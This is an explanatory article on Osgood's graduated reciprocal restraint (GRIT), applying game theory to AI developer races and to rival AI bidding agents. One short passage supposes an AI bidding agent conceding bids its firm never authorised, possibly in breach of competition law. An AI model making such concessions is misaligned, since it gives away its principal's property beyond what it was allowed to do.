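# Graduated reciprocal restraint as a way to de-escalate AI competition

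## Why rivals escalate when both would gain from restraint

Graduated reciprocal restraint is a method for winding down a rivalry. One side makes a small concession, announces it, and invites the other side to reciprocate. It concedes more only if the other side does so. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed the method in 1962 with the nuclear arms race in mind. Rivalries involving artificial intelligence (AI) now raise the same problem, which two simple cases illustrate.

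Suppose two retailers each use an AI agent to buy advertising slots in an online auction, with instructions to keep the firm's ads on top. One agent raises its bids by 10%. The other loses slots, so it bids slightly more than the first. After a few thousand rounds, the firms split the slots much as they did at the start, but pay three times the price. Each bid was a sensible reply to the one before, and neither agent malfunctioned.

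Suppose two AI developers each spend eight weeks testing a new model for dangerous behaviour before releasing it. One shortens its tests to six weeks and wins customers by launching early, so the other cuts to five. A year later both test for two weeks and neither has gained an advantage. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic, citing competitive pressure, dropped a pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive said unilateral commitments made little sense with competitors "blazing ahead". In its new policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The argument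 may well be correct, but every developer can make it about the others, and nobody slows down while they all do.

Both cases are *escalating contests*, rivalries in which each side's effort prompts the other to spend more effort, but neither gains much advantage. Van Evera describes a similar idea in *Three Types of Spirals*, where a spiral is a conflict in which each side's hostile behaviour provokes more hostility from the other. In the auction, the AI agents are *delegates*, which act in the contest on behalf of someone else. The retailers are their *principals*, who bear the result. A principal can be a person, a company or a state.

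The leading AI developers could in theory slow down whenever they liked, as Huamani and Chan (2026) observed in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, but the slowdowns that company heads proposed in September 2026 depend on others joining in. Developers also have a financial reason not to slow down. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that more than $7 trillion will go into scaling AI over five years, and the developers have to earn a return on it by outpacing one another.

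The reasoning behind such contests is much older than AI. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might also build one. Its author reasoned that Britain would spend a good deal of money and be no better off if both empires built, but would be much worse off if only Russia did, so he recommended building. Jervis points out that the memorandum left out the possibility that neither side would build.

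### Two games

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of the problem. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, sides A and B each choose between holding back and escalating. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both escalate, each gets 1. If only one escalates, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the auction, 5 represents winning nearly all the slots at a moderate price, and 1 represents winning half the slots at a ruinous price.

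If the game is played only once, neither side has a reason to hold back. If B holds back, A gets 5 by escalating and 3 by holding back. If B escalates, A gets 1 by escalating and 0 by holding back. A does better by escalating in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to B, so both escalate and get 1 each when they could have gotten 3 each by holding back. Letting A go first does not help, because B still prefers 5 to 3 after seeing A hold back.

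Repetition can change this. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* of another, and that each side holds back until the other escalates, then escalates for good. Steady restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² + …, or 3/(1 − *w*). Escalating at once brings 5 now and 1 in every later round, or 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Restraint is worth at least as much when *w* is one half or more, so with these payoffs an even chance of another round makes cooperation possible. Two sides that each expect permanent escalation will still escalate, however, because neither gains by being the only one to stop. Cooperation also fails if both sides know which round is last. Both escalate in that round because no later round remains in which they could be punished. Restraint in the round before therefore can't secure cooperation in the last one, so both escalate then too, and the same reasoning applies to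 every earlier round.

The *stag hunt*, which takes its name from a story of Rousseau's, has a different order of preferences. Hunters who all keep their posts will catch a stag and eat well. A hunter who leaves to chase a rabbit gets a smaller meal and spoils the hunt for everyone else. What each hunter wants most is for all of them to stay. The same four numbers, rearranged, describe this game:

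| Outcome | A's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | A's payoff in the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 5 |
| A escalates alone | 5 | 3 |
| Both escalate | 1 | 1 |
| A holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the stag hunt with these payoffs, A should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. That threshold depends heavily on what A stands to lose. If holding back alone yields −10 instead of 0, A needs to be about 85 per cent sure of B. Jervis similarly argues that a hunter who will starve if he goes without food that day is likely to take the rabbit, however much he likes venison and trusts his companions. A hunter who voices doubts about the others also gives them grounds to doubt him.

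A first concession therefore has to achieve something different in each game. Suppose B sees A hold back. In the stag hunt, B now gets 5 for restraint and 3 for escalation, so it holds back too. Changing B's *beliefs* about what A will do was enough. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 3 for restraint and 5 for escalation, so it escalates. Reassurance even gives B slightly more reason to escalate, because escalating gains it 2 points over restraint when it expects A to hold back, but only 1 when it expects A to escalate. Here the concession has to change B's *incentives*, which it can do if it opens a series in which A's next step depends on B's response.

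Jervis, drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, describes building such a series by breaking a large transaction into many small ones. Each side can then check at every step whether the other has cooperated. It loses little if the other cheats, and it would gain little from cheating once compared with continuing to cooperate. A long enough series also turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Suppose *w* is 0.8, and each side chooses at the outset between permanent escalation and restraint that lasts until the other escalates. Mutual restraint is now worth 15 to each side, escalating against a restrained rival 9, mutual escalation 5, and restraint against an escalating rival 4. Each side's best choice therefore depends again on what it expects the other to do.

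### Which game is the AI race?

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a rule for telling the games apart when the competitors are countries. In their model, two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thought in most or all economic and military tasks. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace, at which it puts less into reducing risk. The first to reach AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control over the system or war between great powers. If only one accelerates, the other reaches AGI first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

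Accelerating against a baseline rival then adds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) to a country's expected payoff and subtracts *c*, the loss from the shared danger. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c*, and a coordination game with the stag hunt's structure if the gain is smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is one quarter, so the gain is 2. If *c* is 1, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If only the danger changes, and *c* is 3, each prefers the baseline provided the other keeps to it.

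*Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (Babic and Wong, 2026) argues that competition between the United States and China is already a stag hunt, because one country's use of an AI model does not use the model up, and because both would gain from trade and from preventing dangerous mistakes. These gains are real, but two countries can both run a model while one gets a military advantage from having had it first. Whether the competition is a stag hunt depends on how large that advantage is relative to the shared danger.

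The rivals may also disagree about how large the benefits and risks are. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see them the same way, but acknowledge that real governments may not. Views differ widely even within the United States. Mills quotes President Trump's statement that "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" alongside the view of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher at the AI company OpenAI, that AI cannot be scaled up safely. If one side believes it is in a stag hunt and the other believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, the first may offer reassurance and the second may see a chance to gain an advantage.

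Repetition protects restraint less here than in the auction, because the arrival of AGI would end the game. Abraham and colleagues let AGI arrive in each round with a fixed probability and let countries earn smaller returns from AI in the meantime. For countries that fix their pace in advance, restraint is stable only if these interim returns are higher under restraint by a wide enough margin. With the illustrative numbers above and a danger of 1, the margin has to exceed about 0.11 if AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, and 1 if the chance is one in two. If the race has this structure, a first concession is more likely to succeed early, while both sides still expect many more rounds.

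### Fear and ambition

Countries that want only to be safe can still end up in an escalating contest. Jervis explains this by the *security dilemma*, in which many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also seize Germany's colonies and cut off its trade. Germany therefore had reason to fear the British navy whatever Britain intended.

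People who overlook the dilemma tend to mistake a rival's fear for a sign of guilt. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, assured a Senate committee that the treaty founding NATO was aimed only at armed aggression, and a senator compared it to a law against burglary, which only burglars need to fear. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection to the treaty was evidence of Soviet aggression. The Soviet Union could reason the same way about American objections to Soviet arms.

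In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted this kind of conflict with one that has the opposite cause. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, compares the two (Jervis wrote only of "deterrence"; the term "deterrence model" is the handout's). In the *spiral model*, one side punishes the other in the hope of better behaviour, but the punishment frightens or angers the other side, which behaves worse. The first side concludes that it was too lenient and punishes harder, and a minor difference can grow into a war. A concession helps here because it removes some of the fear.

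In the *deterrence model*, the trouble starts when one side makes a concession to an aggressor. The aggressor takes it as proof that threats work and makes further demands. When the conceding side finally stands firm, the aggressor no longer believes its warnings and may go far enough to start a war. Jervis's example is British policy towards Hitler. Many in Britain blamed the First World War on needless mutual suspicion, so they were inclined towards a policy that would have suited a Germany with limited and legitimate grievances.

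A concession can invite pressure even from a rival less extreme than Hitler. Jervis warns that a side which seems to have little choice but to cooperate exposes itself to a kind of blackmail, because the other can threaten to stop cooperating unless it gets more. The handout adds that yielding to a strong rival is riskier than yielding to a weak one, because the strong rival is more likely to consider its own threats credible. Yielding to a claim that the rival knows is illegitimate sets a wider precedent. The worst concession is a cumulative one, an asset that helps the rival take the next. A lead in AI would be cumulative if each model sped up the building of its successor.

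The conceding side cannot tell from any of this whether its rival is frightened or an aggressor. An aggressor has reason to pose as frightened, and some aggressors, according to the handout, sincerely do not see themselves as aggressors. A small concession can test which kind the rival is without risking much, but only if four premises hold.

A side can risk restraint only if it could survive being exploited. Jervis observes that such a side does not have to act out of fear of what the other might do and can wait to find out. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could leave an aggressor alone until its intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers all around it and would have been in grave danger if it had waited that long.

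For mutual restraint to work, the rival must believe the concession is sincere, and the side that made it must be able to tell whether the rival has responded. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky (2023) distinguish three ways this can fail: a side may be uncertain what its adversary wants or can do, may observe the adversary's actions imperfectly, or may misjudge what the adversary believes. Rivals may suspect that a developer announcing longer safety tests is covering for a late product. If one retailer's bidding agent makes a concession and a competitor's agent then bids less for advertising, the competitor may be reciprocating, or its budget may have run out.

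Finally, whoever concedes must have the authority to do so. An AI agent that lowers its bids gives up advertising that belongs to the firm it represents, and if the firm told it to hold the top slot, the firm may never have agreed to that. The firm may not be free to agree, since competition law forbids rival bidders to coordinate on low prices.

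## Osgood's proposal and how it differs from tit-for-tat

Osgood taught language and communication at the University of Illinois and came to the arms race from that field. The title of his 1959 article, *Suggestions for winning the real war with communism*, treats the Cold War as a contest that the West should win, and he did not write as a pacifist. His method had a name by 1960, when he published *Graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction*, and he set it out in full in the 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender*. The initials GRIT now usually stand for "graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction". An *initiative* is a concession that one side makes before the rival has promised anything in return.

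Osgood thought that since each superpower was so quick to copy the other's hostile moves, it might also copy friendly ones. In a 1961 talk at Harvard, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'*, he argued that every move in the Cold War provoked a military reaction and confirmed each side's picture of the other as an enemy. For a friendlier exchange, he pointed to early 1961, when a Soviet gesture over a captured American reconnaissance plane, followed by Kennedy's assurance that U-2 spy flights had stopped, changed the tone of editorials in both countries. He called the result he wanted "an arms race in reverse", according to Clinton St. Quarterly (1987), which quotes his 1962 book at length. *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), by the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz, quotes a similar argument from the political scientist Mulford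 Sibley. Sibley observed that each side had built up the arms race through its own decisions, without negotiation, and asked whether unilateral steps towards peace could be as effective.

The two directions differ, however, because a government that ignores a rival's new missiles puts itself in danger, while one that ignores a rival's concession is, if anything, a little safer than before. Osgood therefore needed some other pressure on the rival to respond, and he found it in public opinion. His article *An Analysis of the Cold War Mentality* (1961) assumes that if one side kept up carefully graduated steps for long enough, opinion inside and outside the rival country would force it to reciprocate, which is a lot to assume about a government that controls its own press.

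### The rules and the reasons for them

Both superpowers had already tried friendly gestures, mostly without success. In his 1961 article, Osgood blamed the way they made them. They did not announce the gestures beforehand or say what a response might look like, did not follow one gesture with another as part of a consistent policy, and used the gestures against each other. Most of his rules correct one of these faults.

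The initiator should announce each step publicly before taking it, and present it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension. If a state closes a base quietly, its rival has no reason to read the closure as restraint, since the state may be saving money or moving the troops somewhere more threatening. An announcement also lets the rival check whether the initiator does what it said. The initiator therefore has to carry out the step on the date it gave, because a missed date would lead the rival to discount the next announcement. Osgood told his Harvard audience that words would be misunderstood until deeds clarified them.

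Osgood did not want the rival to be able to predict the field, place or time of a step before it was announced. He was trying to end a standoff in which each side waits for the other to concede first. A rival that expects a concession can wait for it, or demand it as its due and feel no obligation to reciprocate.

Each announcement should include an explicit invitation to reciprocate "in some form". *Reciprocation* here means a concession that the rival makes in response to the initiative, not one it would have made anyway. In his talk, Osgood suggested steps that are peaceful in themselves and give the other side a model for an equivalent step. One of his examples was to make the American early-warning system work in both directions, so that it would also show the Soviet Union that no American attack was coming. Horowitz goes further and counts an initiative as genuine only if it comes without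 a demand for a reply. A demand makes the step look like an opening bid, and leaders who comply can look weak at home. An invitation lets them present their response as their own idea.

Osgood wanted initiatives in many fields, including arms, science, culture, trade and law, and in different parts of the world. Spreading concessions out makes them less likely to add up to a serious weakness in any one field. It also gives the rival more chances to find a reply it can safely make.

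The initiator also keeps its power to retaliate, including its nuclear forces, which Osgood thought provided the security that made small risks acceptable. The Belfer Center describes his proposal as requiring each step to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security. Osgood seems to have later decided that the initiator's security needed more emphasis. The nonproliferation scholar Sarah Bidgood notes that his 1980 restatement has ten criteria and does much more to protect the initiator against a rival that defects.

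One of Osgood's rules ties the risk of each step to how much the rival has reciprocated so far. Under another, the initiator continues for a considerable time whether or not the rival reciprocates, and even if tensions rise elsewhere. The two can be reconciled if reciprocation determines only the size of the next concession, not whether it comes. The rival then keeps receiving small concessions, and gets larger ones only if it reciprocates. The initiator persists because a suspicious government will probably take the first concession for a trick and needs to see several before it changes its mind.

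Osgood's remaining rule is that the initiator must sincerely want to reduce tension, because allies and enemies would soon notice if it did not. Sincerity is hard to observe directly, but outsiders could more easily check Horowitz's condition that the initiator not raise military spending on the assumption that the rival is about to attack.

These rules all concern whether the initiator can safely take its step, whether the rival believes it, and whether anyone can recognise the rival's response. They do not address whether the initiator has the authority to make the concession. Osgood was advising governments, which could give up what was theirs, so he had little reason to ask whether an agent might be giving away someone else's property.

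### The procedure, and one run through it

Put in order, the rules give roughly this procedure for the initiator:

1. Declare a general policy of reducing tension. Work out your *exposure*, the most you could lose if the rival exploited your concessions, and rule out any step that would leave you unable to retaliate.
2. Choose a small step. Announce it with a date, and invite the rival to respond, suggesting some forms that a response could take.
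3. Carry out the step on that date, where the rival can see it.
4. Give the rival time to respond, then act on what it does:
   - If it **reciprocates fully**, acknowledge this in public and make the next step larger.
   - If it **reciprocates in part**, acknowledge that too, and make the next step larger only in proportion.
   - If it is **silent**, leave the first step in place and take another of about the same risk, preferably in a different field.
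   - If it **exploits** the step, retaliate against that particular act, enough to cancel the gain and no more. Give the reason, and leave the invitation open.
5. Return to step 2. If a long series of steps brings no answer, stop adding to them.

Osgood says to persist for "a considerable time period", which doesn't specify a number of rounds, so two people could follow the same rules and give up years apart.

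Suppose the two AI developers who had cut their safety tests to two weeks each release one new model per round, and developer A decides to try GRIT.

| Round | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Announces a third week of tests, invites B to do more testing too, and runs the tests | Launches after two weeks and makes no comment |
| 2 | Keeps the third week and gives B free use of its testing software | Publishes a summary of its own test results, but still tests for two weeks |
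| 3 | Thanks B publicly and publishes its own results in full | Cuts its tests to one week and launches ahead of A |
| 4 | Withdraws the software until B tests for two weeks again, and keeps its own third week | Returns to two weeks |
| 5 | Restores the software and repeats the invitation | Tests for three weeks |

A continued the series after B's silence in the first round, but did not offer a bigger concession. It offered a slightly bigger one after B's partial answer in the second. When B took advantage in the third round, A could retaliate by withdrawing something whose loss would hurt only B. If longer tests had been A's only initiative, it could have retaliated only by testing less, which would have hurt everyone who used its models. After the fifth round, A can reasonably propose a fourth week, a larger step than any before it.

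The exchange is hypothetical, and its good outcome is an assumption. B could just as easily have stayed silent for all five rounds, used the software, and launched a week ahead of A each time.

### Tit-for-tat and other strategies that resemble GRIT

A player using *tit-for-tat* in a repeated game cooperates in the first round, then copies the other side's last move. Like GRIT, tit-for-tat begins with cooperation, rewards cooperation and punishes exploitation. The two differ in how they respond when the rival refuses to cooperate. Because B had tested for only two weeks in the first round, a tit-for-tat player in A's position would have gone back to two weeks of tests in the second, leaving B with no concession to respond to.

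Tit-for-tat makes its one unprompted offer at the start of a game, but most rivalries are well under way before anyone thinks of ending them. If two tit-for-tat players both escalate in one round, they will both escalate in every round after it. GRIT offers a way out of this cycle, but it gives an unresponsive rival several unreturned concessions, while tit-for-tat gives only one. GRIT also uses announcements, steps of different sizes and replies in a different field, all of which tit-for-tat lacks. The variant tit-for-two-tats is a borderline case. It retaliates only after two refusals in a row, which makes it as patient as a short run of GRIT, but its concessions never grow and it makes no announcement, so the rival has to work out the policy from the moves alone.

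Both critics and supporters confused GRIT with *unilateral disarmament*, and the two proposals circulated together. *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of *Daedalus*, printed Erich Fromm's case for unilateral disarmament alongside a paper by Schelling on reciprocal measures. Horowitz defines unilateral disarmament as the rapid and total dismantling of a country's armed forces, or at least of its nuclear arsenal, whatever the opponent does. Its supporters expect the opponent to follow, but the plan does not depend on it. In GRIT, every step after the first few small ones depends on the opponent reciprocating. A 1960 working paper, printed in The Harvard Crimson's *Unilateral Steps Toward Disarmament*, has elements of both. Its call for "independent American initiatives, by acts and not proposals" resembles Osgood's proposal, but it based these initiatives on a rejection of deterrence, and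 one of its examples was the destruction of thermonuclear weapons. Scrapping a few old bombs and inviting a reply would be an initiative in Osgood's sense, but scrapping the whole arsenal would be disarmament, since it would leave nothing to retaliate with and no larger step to offer later.

*Appeasement* means giving a rival something it demands, usually under threat, in the hope of satisfying it. In GRIT, the initiator chooses the concession and does not enlarge it if the rival gives nothing in return. The two can still be hard to tell apart, as with Osgood's suggestion of withdrawing from some foreign bases. Closing a base the rival has never mentioned is an initiative, but if the rival has spent a year threatening war over that base, closing it looks like surrender, and the rival may conclude that threats work. An initiator who wants to avoid this can begin with something the rival has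 not asked for.

In a *negotiated treaty*, neither side has to act until both have promised to. Osgood wanted initiatives to give talks the momentum they lacked and so lead to treaties, but he described GRIT itself as "more like courtship than marriage". In 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere so long as other states did not. A halt like this starts as an initiative, because the rival has promised nothing. It becomes a bargaining chip if the government later threatens to resume tests unless the rival accepts a particular clause. If two governments secretly agree to announce "unilateral" halts on the same day, they have in effect made a treaty.

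Some moral principles, most famously Kant's categorical imperative, tell each party to act as it would want everyone to act. A side that follows such a principle in the prisoner's dilemma cooperates even if its rival exploits it every time. In the first round, outsiders could not distinguish developer A from a developer that tests its models for three weeks because it thinks every developer should. The difference would show only later, because the developer acting on principle would have no reason to move to four weeks when its rival reached three, or to drop the third week if its rival failed to reciprocate for years.

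### Etzioni's gradualism and the search for a theory

In *The hard way to peace* (1962), published the same year as Osgood's book, the sociologist Amitai Etzioni proposed a similar strategy, which he called *gradualism*. There and in talks he gave at the time, he favoured opening with limited gestures that required nothing in return, to establish communication and some trust, and then moving to reciprocal steps. In a talk described in The Harvard Crimson's *'Gradualist' Stresses Synchronized Peace*, he wanted the superpowers to reduce conventional weapons first, because these were used in armed subversion, and nuclear weapons second. He saw a freeze on new weapons as only a halfway stage towards abolishing them. Etzioni called this a policy of "maximum gain, minimum regret", since the early gestures would do little harm if they failed.

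Gradualism therefore sets the order of its phases and its end point, whereas in GRIT both depend on the rival's responses. Osgood also relied on public opinion to make governments reciprocate, but Etzioni told the same Harvard audience that trying to educate Americans about the various routes to peace was hopeless, and that senators responded only to powerful groups. He looked to churches and unions, which could deliver votes in blocs. If Etzioni was right, Osgood's mechanism was weak even in a democracy with a free press, unless someone organised public opinion first.

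Horowitz's subtitle, *A Strategy in Search of a Theory*, became a summary of what critics found missing. He saw deterrence and disarmament as rival theories of how peace comes about, and unilateral initiatives as only one method of pursuing disarmament. The method could not explain why a rival would follow, so its supporters relied on assumptions that Horowitz thought were unproven.

He took them to assume that the American and Soviet systems were becoming more alike. He replied that even if the two economies were, the ideological contest had become so useful for motivating citizens on both sides that neither government could easily act on the resemblance. Etzioni did expect the two sides to converge, so the criticism applies to him. But GRIT doesn't require convergence, because a rival needs only some shared interest to have a reason to reciprocate. The Belfer Center points out that the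 superpowers had many conflicting interests in 1963 but shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war and limiting the cost of the arms race.

Horowitz also argued that the strategy required altruism to be as strong a motive as self-interest. This is his weakest objection, because even purely selfish sides can cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Horowitz's doubts about psychology are harder to answer. He wrote that officials under stress behave irrationally, especially when rational behaviour brings them so little reward, and that years of hostility had hardened into national positions that good arguments would not change. Initiatives might even create new fears, such as those of workers whose jobs depended on making weapons. Osgood agreed that hostility distorted judgement, which was why he wanted deeds in place of arguments. A government could also begin in fields where few jobs were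 at stake. But when Horowitz wrote, neither man had much evidence that deeds would succeed where arguments had failed, a question researchers soon began to test in laboratories.

Later psychologists supplied some of the missing theory. *The social psychology of arms control and reciprocation* analyses an initiative as an interaction between an initiator who tries to manage an impression and a receiver who has to interpret it. It also examines the conditions under which adversaries reciprocate. On this account, what follows an initiative depends on the receiver as well as the initiator. This is a more modest and more defensible claim than Osgood's, which was that sustained initiatives would *force* a response.

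Horowitz wanted to keep unilateral initiatives. He partly credited them with the Moscow–Washington hotline and the 1963 test-ban treaty, although he warned against counting every thaw as a success for the method. His main disagreement with Osgood was about order. To Osgood, disarmament talks seemed futile until initiatives had improved the atmosphere. Horowitz thought initiatives were more feasible once talks were under way, and proposed starting with bilateral measures such as fixed yearly cuts in arms spending and joint research on radiation hazards. Each may be right about different rivalries, because rivals who already talk can quickly clear up a misread gesture, but those who refuse to meet must rely on gestures alone.

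Bidgood quotes a more recent objection from the scholar Nicholas Wheeler, that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who has been trustworthy over small matters will remain so when the stakes are higher. Each successful round makes the next concession larger, and therefore more tempting to exploit. A patient aggressor could reciprocate four small steps to profit from the fifth. Osgood's insistence on keeping the power to retaliate limits the damage, but only if the initiator can judge how large a concession it could safely lose.

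## How large a concession can be and how to answer the rival's move

Osgood told the initiator to start with small risks and take larger ones as the rival reciprocated. His rules leave open how fast the steps can grow and how to respond to a hostile move that may have been a mistake.

### When a single step is worth taking

Suppose the initiator of a concession loses *c* if the rival ignores it and has a net gain of *b* if the rival reciprocates. If the chance of reciprocation is *p*, the initiator gains *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is positive when *p* is greater than *c*/(*b* + *c*). In an invented example, an AI developer might lose 2 units of profit by testing its model for an extra week alone, and gain 6 if its rival added a week too. It should add the week if it thinks the chance of its rival doing the same is greater than 2/(6 + 2), or 25%.

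A step twice as large, with 4 to lose and 12 to gain, has the same threshold, so making a step smaller doesn't change the odds it needs. Starting small still makes sense because the initiator may have misjudged *p*, and a small step lets it find out with less to lose.

The formula also leaves out whether the initiator could survive the loss. A step with a 90% chance of a large gain and a 10% chance of bankruptcy may look excellent on average, but a firm that takes ten such steps has about a 65% chance of going bankrupt. The initiator therefore needs a separate limit on how much it risks, whatever the odds. Risk also accumulates under GRIT because the initiator leaves its unanswered steps in place, so four steps that each put 2 at risk put 8 at risk together.

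The same formula gives a rough idea of how long to persist with a silent rival. Suppose the initiator thinks there is an even chance that the rival is willing to reciprocate, and that a willing rival would answer any given step half the time while an unwilling one would never answer. The chance of an answer to the first step is then 25%. Each silence makes it likelier that the rival is unwilling, so the chance falls to about 17% for the second step, 10% for the third and 6% for the fourth. If an answer is worth 6, the initiator barely has reason to try once. If the first answer would open a long series of exchanges worth 20, the chance needed to justify a step drops to 9%, and the initiator should try three times and then stop. Persisting through silence, as Osgood recommended, therefore makes sense only if a first answer would lead to many further exchanges.

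### How fast the steps can grow

Schelling's method of splitting a large exchange into small ones limits exposure, but it can be very slow if the pieces are all equal. *Iterated Trust Kickstarters*, a forum post, imagines two rival clans that would each have to put a million dollars into a joint venture. Putting in $10 at a time would take them 100,000 rounds, but starting at $10 and doubling the stake each round would take only 17.

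Each larger step puts more at risk, but the gains from earlier steps can cover the loss. Suppose, for illustration, that an initiator takes steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8. It loses the size of the step if the rival betrays it and gains three times that size if the rival reciprocates.

| Rival betrays at | Earlier gains | Loss | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Step of 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
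| Step of 4 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Step of 8 | 21 | 8 | 13 |

The initiator can lose at most 1 over the whole series, whereas a side that conceded all 15 units at once could lose 15. With gains this large, the steps could triple each time and the initiator would still never end up more than 1 behind. But if the steps doubled and each answered step brought in only half its own size, betrayal at the fourth step would leave the initiator 4.5 worse off.

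The sum also assumes that the rival cannot take back the earlier gains. A retailer that spends less on advertising during a three-month truce keeps the savings when the truce ends. But a state that dismantles a few missiles may be able to rebuild them within a year, in which case its rival should not count all of that gain as permanent.

Wheeler's objection, that a rival may be trustworthy only over small matters, is harder to answer. Suppose the rival would gain twice the size of any step it betrayed. Betraying a first step of size 1 would gain it 2, but if it knows the schedule, it can reciprocate three times and then gain 16 by betraying a fourth step of size 8. A sincere rival would also reciprocate the first three steps, so the initiator can infer very little from that record about the rival's intentions or what it will do at the fourth.

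In *Starting small in project choice*, Hua and Watson (2022) work out how slowly the stakes must rise when a partner might betray. In their model, a principal sets the stakes of a project each period, from zero to a maximum, and an agent then cooperates or betrays. Both gain from cooperation in proportion to the stakes. Betrayal ends the relationship, harms the principal in proportion to the stakes, and gives the agent a benefit whose size only the agent knows. A "good" agent gains more by cooperating for ever than by betraying. A "bad" agent will betray sooner or later, and the principal wants this to happen while the stakes are low.

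A bad agent can betray now for a payoff of *x* per unit of stakes, or it can cooperate once more for the ordinary payoff *d* and betray next period at higher stakes, discounting that later payoff by a factor *δ*. It betrays now only if the stakes will grow by a factor of less than (*x* − *d*)/(*δx*). With the numbers from one of Hua and Watson's examples, the threshold is growth of about 7% a period for the greediest agents and 1% for the least greedy. The greediest drop out first, so growth has to slow down as the relationship goes on.

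That is far slower than doubling. At 5% growth, the two clans would need about 175 rounds to put in their million dollars. An initiator can increase its steps quickly and rely on earlier gains to cover a betrayal, or increase them slowly and learn whether it can trust the other side, but it can't fully do both. The better choice depends on how much it would lose from a betrayal. When the principal's loss is greater than anything a bad agent could gain, the principal does best if bad agents betray immediately. When its loss is smaller than even the least greedy bad agent's gain, it does best if they cooperate until the stakes reach their maximum, because it profits from their cooperation until then.

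Hua and Watson also found that the principal can undermine its own test. If every bad agent would betray in the first period, an agent that cooperates must be good, and the principal will want to raise the stakes straight to the maximum. But a bad agent that expects this will cooperate once and then betray at full stakes. An initiator encouraged by the rival's first reciprocal step faces the same temptation, and the rival can probably anticipate it. Committing to a slow schedule in advance therefore helps, although this is hard to reconcile with Osgood's advice to keep the field and timing of steps unpredictable. An initiator could perhaps announce a limit on how fast its concessions will grow without announcing what they will be.

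If the stakes rise slowly enough, cooperation can begin even when good agents are rare. In one of the worked examples, the principal starts at about 30% of the maximum stakes when a third of agents are good, and at 17% when a fifth are. If it could choose only between full stakes and none, it would trust no one once good agents became scarce enough. *Starting Small and Commitment* (Watson, 1999) reaches a similar conclusion for partners who are unsure of each other, finding that two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at the start. These results show what is possible in equilibrium, where both sides understand the game and a betrayal is obvious. A real initiator may not be able to count on either condition.

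Biologists have proposed a strategy of this kind, *raise-the-stakes*, for animals that can vary how much they help one another. A player gives a little at first and gives more if its partner matches it. *The development of cooperative relationships* reports an experiment in which people chose how much money to give a partner. They increased their gifts over successive rounds and closely followed changes in what the partner gave. But close matching makes concessions shrink if each side undervalues what it receives. If each side sees the other's concession as worth 90% of its real value and matches that amount, concessions fall to about a third of their original size after ten moves, even though both sides think they have been fair.

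### Answering a move that may be a mistake

A rival may make a move it did not intend. A bidding agent may raise its bids because of a software fault, or a developer may cut its tests short because the testing team fell ill. If both sides play tit-for-tat, one unintended move can start a cycle of retaliation.

If A and B each copy the other's last move, and A escalates by accident after a long period of cooperation, B escalates in the next round while A returns to restraint. They then take turns escalating, and with prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each gets 5 and 0 in turn. Only another slip can end this, and it may either restore cooperation or tip both players into mutual escalation. If accidental escalation and accidental restraint are equally common, the players spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations. Each therefore averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4,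 or 2.25 a round, instead of the 3 they would get from steady cooperation. The long-run average is the same however rare the slips are, because rarer slips start fewer feuds but also take longer to end them.

The average depends on whether slips tend toward escalation or restraint. It can be anywhere between 1 and 3, according to a formula in Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. If accidental escalation is four times as common as accidental restraint, the average is 1.56. Tense rivalries are probably closer to this case, because frightened people more often mistake a harmless move for a hostile one than the reverse.

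*Generous tit-for-tat* is one remedy. The player always answers restraint with restraint, but after an escalation it forgives with some probability *q* instead of always retaliating. If *q* is too high, a selfish rival will take advantage, and there are two ways it might do so:

- It could escalate once and then return to restraint. It gains 2 in the first round, by getting 5 instead of 3. In the next round the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − *q*, and the rival gets 0 instead of 3. The expected punishment is 3(1 − *q*), which is at least 2 as long as *q* is no more than one third.
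- It could escalate in every round. It then gets 5 when the other player forgives and 1 otherwise, or 1 + 4*q* on average. This is no better than the 3 it gets from steady cooperation as long as *q* is no more than one half.

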